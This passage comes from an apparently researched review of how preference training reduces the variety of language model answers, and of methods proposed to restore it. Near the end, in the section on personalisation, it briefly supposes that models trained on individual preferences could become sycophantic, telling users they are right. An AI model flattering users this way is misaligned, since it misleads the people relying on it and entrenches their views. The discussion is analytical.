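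### What could interrupt a loop

In the toy calculation, evidence from outside the loop can keep opinion from drifting all the way to unanimity. Suppose people's opinions still move a quarter of the way towards the model each round, but their own experience also pulls them a quarter of the way back towards 60/40. The split then settles at 75/25. The majority is still larger than it would have been without the model, and the model gives the majority's answer 90% of the time.

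Outside evidence helps less if people count recycled opinions as new. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, everyone keeps making fresh measurements, but above the threshold these no longer matter. People would need to notice when the model is repeating what they told it, or check its answers and reject those that fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population that can learn from an AI system, which tracks the population's average. The simulations concern Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off because fewer people learn for themselves. The paradox disappeared when people could relearn something for themselves after a copied answer failed.

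Training can also use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. When a program checks a mathematical answer, as in the last stage of Olmo 3's training, a wrong answer scores badly even if 60% of people prefer it. Programs can't check answers to questions such as whether rent control is fair, so a feedback loop between models and users could more easily change opinions on them without anybody noticing an error.

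A full test would need at least two rounds of training. Researchers could randomly assign people to use either a preference-trained model or the version from just before preference training for several months, then have both groups rate the same pairs of answers. Training a separate new model on each group's ratings would show whether exposure to the first model's habits strengthens those habits in the next. Qiu, He and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run randomised experiments on feedback, since they control the chatbots and can follow users for long periods. Outside researchers could run smaller experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

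## Whether changing how ratings are used restores variety

In the toy calculation, the loop between models and users stops if the model reproduces its raters' 60/40 split instead of exaggerating it. Researchers have proposed several ways to get closer to this. Each also tests whether pooling and sharpening reduce variety, because if they do, changing them should restore it. But a change could also restore variety that was lost for another reason, so its success wouldn't establish the cause.

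### Changing the objective

The usual KL penalty does two jobs. It keeps the model close to the reference model, and it discourages the model from concentrating on a few answers. A developer who lowers β so that the model can learn more from raters therefore also weakens the protection of variety. Slocum and colleagues separate the two jobs in a method called Soft Preference Learning, which maximises

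E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π), the entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is high when the model gives answers that the reference model considers improbable. If α equals β, the last two terms add up to the ordinary KL penalty. With two answers, the best model's odds are

π(A) / π(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B))^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

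With α at 1, the raters' odds keep their original size, which gives proportional representation if the reference model has little influence. In the earlier example, the reference model gives A 90% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer B. With β at 0.1, the ordinary objective made the model give B 86% of the time. Setting α to 1 with the same β lowers that to 55%, close to the raters' 60%.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on a small Mistral model, using the human ratings in HH-RLHF. They compared it with the usual way to get more variety from a DPO model, raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each next word more random. In all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature. It also beat three more refined sampling methods in six of the nine.

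Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more probable throughout an answer, and one bad word can ruin the text that follows. Soft Preference Learning instead evens out the probabilities of whole answers, leaving their order unchanged. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept reusing the same name for the doctor. At a temperature of 1.4, some of its stories turned into non-words and fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning varied the details while producing much less garbled text.

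Even so, Slocum and colleagues recommend keeping α below 1, because quality starts to fall as α rises. They suspect that some disagreement in the ratings is error, which some sharpening removes. But this compromise can still leave minority preferences with very little representation. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the settings used for their doctor stories, an 80/20 split among raters becomes a 99.9/0.1 split in the model's answers if the reference model gives both answers equally often.

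The ratings stayed the same, so this result is good evidence that the objective controls variety. It is weaker evidence that the objective caused the original loss of variety, because rewarding entropy would add variety to a model regardless of what had made its answers less varied. The main chat experiments measured how much answers differed, but did not measure whether minority preferences appeared in proportion to their support.

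Simply loosening the penalty isn't a reliable alternative. *SAGE* (2026) reviews efforts to weaken or replace it when training on problems with checkable answers. Models often solved more problems when allowed many attempts at each, but training became less stable and accuracy on a single attempt could fall.

### Raising the scores of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the scores instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a good answer A that the reference model gives often, and raises the score of any rarer good answer B to

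r(A) + β · log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B))

This bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference for A. If the reference model gives A 30% of the time and B 1%, and β is 0.1, B scores 0.34 points more than A, and the best model gives both equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety without a loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

MARA isn't designed to produce answers in proportion to raters' preferences. If 80% of raters prefer A and 20% prefer B, and the developer counts both as good, the model would give each half the time. If only A meets the developer's threshold for a good answer, MARA doesn't make B more likely. MARA can also restore answers that fine-tuning made rare, provided the model still produces them occasionally, so its success doesn't show that preference training removed them.

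Inverse probability scaling offers a cleaner test of one cause, the feedback loop in which answers that a model already gives often have more influence on its next update. Sinha and colleagues designed the method to stop this loop by dividing each answer's score by that answer's share of the model's current samples. Suppose three of ten samples give one good answer, two give another, and all five score 1. The scaled scores are about 3.3 and 5, so each answer contributes a total of 10 and the more common one has no extra influence.

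They tested this on puzzles with many valid solutions, all of which a program could list. The table shows the share of those solutions that each trained model found.

| Puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Find causal graphs that fit experimental results | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Find 3D structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Find logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

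Both versions had the same scoring rules, number of samples and type of KL penalty, so the feedback loop is a convincing explanation for much of the narrowing here. A simpler grid experiment rules out one alternative explanation, that the model never found the other solutions. Two goals earned the same score, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. The model trained with ordinary GRPO reached both goals early in training, then almost entirely stopped reaching the one with fewer paths.

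The method was tested without human ratings and would be hard to apply to them. It counts how often each answer occurs, but two chat answers are rarely identical, so a developer would have to decide which ones mean the same thing. Small samples also make the counts unreliable. With only four samples per problem, the method found 17.6% of the causal graphs, hardly more than ordinary GRPO.

A reward model's scores also have no natural zero, since only the gaps between them predict raters' choices. Inverse probability scaling aims to give each answer in proportion to its score, so answers scored 1 and 2 would appear 33% and 67% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores would change the split to 48% and 52%, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

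### Asking for several answers at once

Users can also get more variety without retraining the model. *Verbalized Sampling*, which argues that raters favour familiar text, proposes asking a model for several responses and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. A model asked for one joke will most likely give the joke it produces most often, whereas a model asked for five will most likely give different ones. According to the paper, asking for probabilities also helps the model approximate the range of jokes it learned as a base model.

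The researchers tried this on models from several companies and collected 30 answers to each prompt. The table shows the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage.

| | One answer per request | Plain list of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The full method raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but some lists may still have repeated answers from others. If any two different jokes are equally far apart, a model that wrote the same five jokes in all six lists would score only about a sixth lower than one that wrote 30 different jokes.

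Asking for a list produced most of the gain, about 60% of it for stories and nearly 90% for jokes. People who compared pairs of texts found a larger benefit from the probabilities for poems and stories. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, stories scored 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with plain lists and 3.06 with probabilities. For jokes, the plain list again produced nearly all of the gain.

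*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities helped less on questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, it raised coverage of the valid answers by 1 to 6 percentage points in three comparisons but lowered it by about 6 in a fourth. With GPT-4o, the placement of the instruction mattered more. A plain request for many answers gave 92.8% coverage in the user's prompt and 76.3% in the system prompt, the background instructions that a developer gives a model.

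In *Verbalized Sampling*, the standard version of the method increased variety but modestly lowered an AI judge's quality scores, especially for smaller models. A version that told the model to think step by step first avoided most of this loss, and larger models' scores rose slightly.

Prompts like these could also improve the examples used to train models. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics questions and another model solve them, then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the results. The Qwen model averaged 26.1% on three mathematics tests when GPT-4.1 had written the training questions one at a time, and 32.7% when it had written them in lists with probabilities. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the Qwen model's own answers became more varied.

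### Is the variety lost or hidden?

*Verbalized Sampling* reports recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity with a prompt. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so they must still have held much of the missing variety. The chat template experiment supports the same conclusion, since removing a few markers brought back headlines about sport and politics.

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of answering can't undo the narrowing, which seems to contradict this. But they tested only suppressing the model's reasoning, and the prompt still asked for a single answer. Their result shows that the reasoning wasn't what kept the variety from appearing, but it doesn't rule out that a different prompt could reveal it. *PRISM* (2026), which describes a training method unrelated to the dataset of the same name, cites their work as a reason to change the model itself.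 Its method trains a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand, and it preserved more variety during later reinforcement learning than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Some variety may be lost altogether. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training left models unable to recognise which answer expressed the opposing value, so asking such a model for five answers is unlikely to help. The unrecovered third of the base model's diversity may include losses like this, but it may also include bad answers that aren't worth recovering.

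Hidden variety can affect users in much the same way as lost variety, because most people who want a joke ask for only one and still get the model's most likely answer. The method's success is also weak evidence about what caused the narrowing. The method increased variety after fine-tuning, RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so it doesn't depend on human raters having favoured familiar text.

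### Giving raters real alternatives

A model can't learn from ratings to give an answer that raters never see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which answers to everyday requests they preferred. The answers expressed different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice for someone dealing with a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

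Developers usually collect up to four answers to a request by sampling independently. For the average model, 15% of these sets contained an answer with traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. The share with an answer that emphasised economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%.

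The researchers then tried to train models towards each kind of value, using either independent samples or the deliberately varied sets. With independent samples, the fine-tuned models beat the original about half the time, no better than chance, even when the samples came from 21 different models. With varied sets, they beat it about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the range of answers offered limits what a model can learn, but it doesn't show how human raters would affect a model.

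The researchers used varied sets of responses to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how raters disagree about a single prompt. HH-RLHF has only one rater per prompt, so it is almost impossible to tell disagreement from error. But better data won't preserve a minority's preferences if the developer still combines the ratings into one score and trains with a low β.

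### Separate scores for different groups

Another option is to group raters by their preferences and train a reward model for each group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried this with 60 simulated raters, split evenly among those who liked concise, detailed and technical answers. A single reward model predicted the raters' choices correctly 46.9% of the time, while separate models were correct 67.9% of the time. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

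These results probably overstate the benefit. Guessing would be right half the time, so the pooled model was a very weak baseline. The simulated groups were also designed to have clear, conflicting tastes, and the researchers didn't train a language model on the scores.

The gain was much smaller with real raters. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 raters of Reddit post summaries into two groups. The pooled model correctly predicted 52.1% of choices, and the groups' own models 53.2% and 52.7%. The raters may have wanted much the same things from a summary, or the models may have failed to capture real differences, since all three were barely better than guessing.

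### Who gets to see the minority's answer

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled ratings serves an average user who may not exist, and that models should learn what each person wants. This would protect people with unusual preferences. It could also make models more sycophantic, since a model that learns what a user likes may learn that the user likes being told they are right.

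In the rent control example, Ana again starts at 6 out of 10 and Ben at 4, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the case they read. Their prompts don't reveal their views, so the case in favour wins 62% of the pooled comparisons. The table compares ordinary pooled training, proportional training and a separate score for each side. The last two columns are averages over many pairs of people like Ana and Ben.

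| Training | Ana reads the case in favour | Ben reads the case in favour | Gap between them (2 at first) | Average view (5 at first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, β = 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Proportional | 62% | 62% | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Personalised | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Personalised training gives Ben the answer he prefers but leaves twice the gap that the other two methods would. Proportional training narrows the gap as much as pooled training does, while moving average opinion much less. It gives the minority's argument to people on both sides, but chance decides which case each person reads. An answer that presented both cases fairly would avoid this, if raters rewarded it.

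Gârbacea recognises that personalisation risks creating filter bubbles and proposes limits on it. A model could adapt its tone, level of detail and format to each user, but facts and safety rules would be the same for everyone. Some personalisation would be allowed on political and moral topics, with safeguards such as letting users inspect and correct what the model has learned about them. Gârbacea also suggests that models could learn that many users don't want to be trapped in a filter bubble. Ordinary ratings may not reveal that wish, because someone can want to hear other views in general and still prefer the agreeable answer each time.

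### What AI companies say they want

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic asks Claude to favour approaches that help people reason well over those that lead to excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". On political topics, Claude should normally offer balanced information and not volunteer its opinions. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid empty validation, so Claude should not simply agree with users either.

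These are defaults that can change with the product. For example, a company that uses Claude for debate practice can turn off balanced perspectives. OpenAI also allows customisation within limits. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, lists "Seek the truth together" among the principles and explains that users and developers can override most of the guidelines.

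A company's published principles describe how it wants its models to behave, not how they do behave. Training a model to follow them could also make its answers more alike. If a judge consistently prefers balanced answers on rent control, the formula for the best model predicts that nearly every answer will be balanced, and a study comparing the answers with one another would find less variety.
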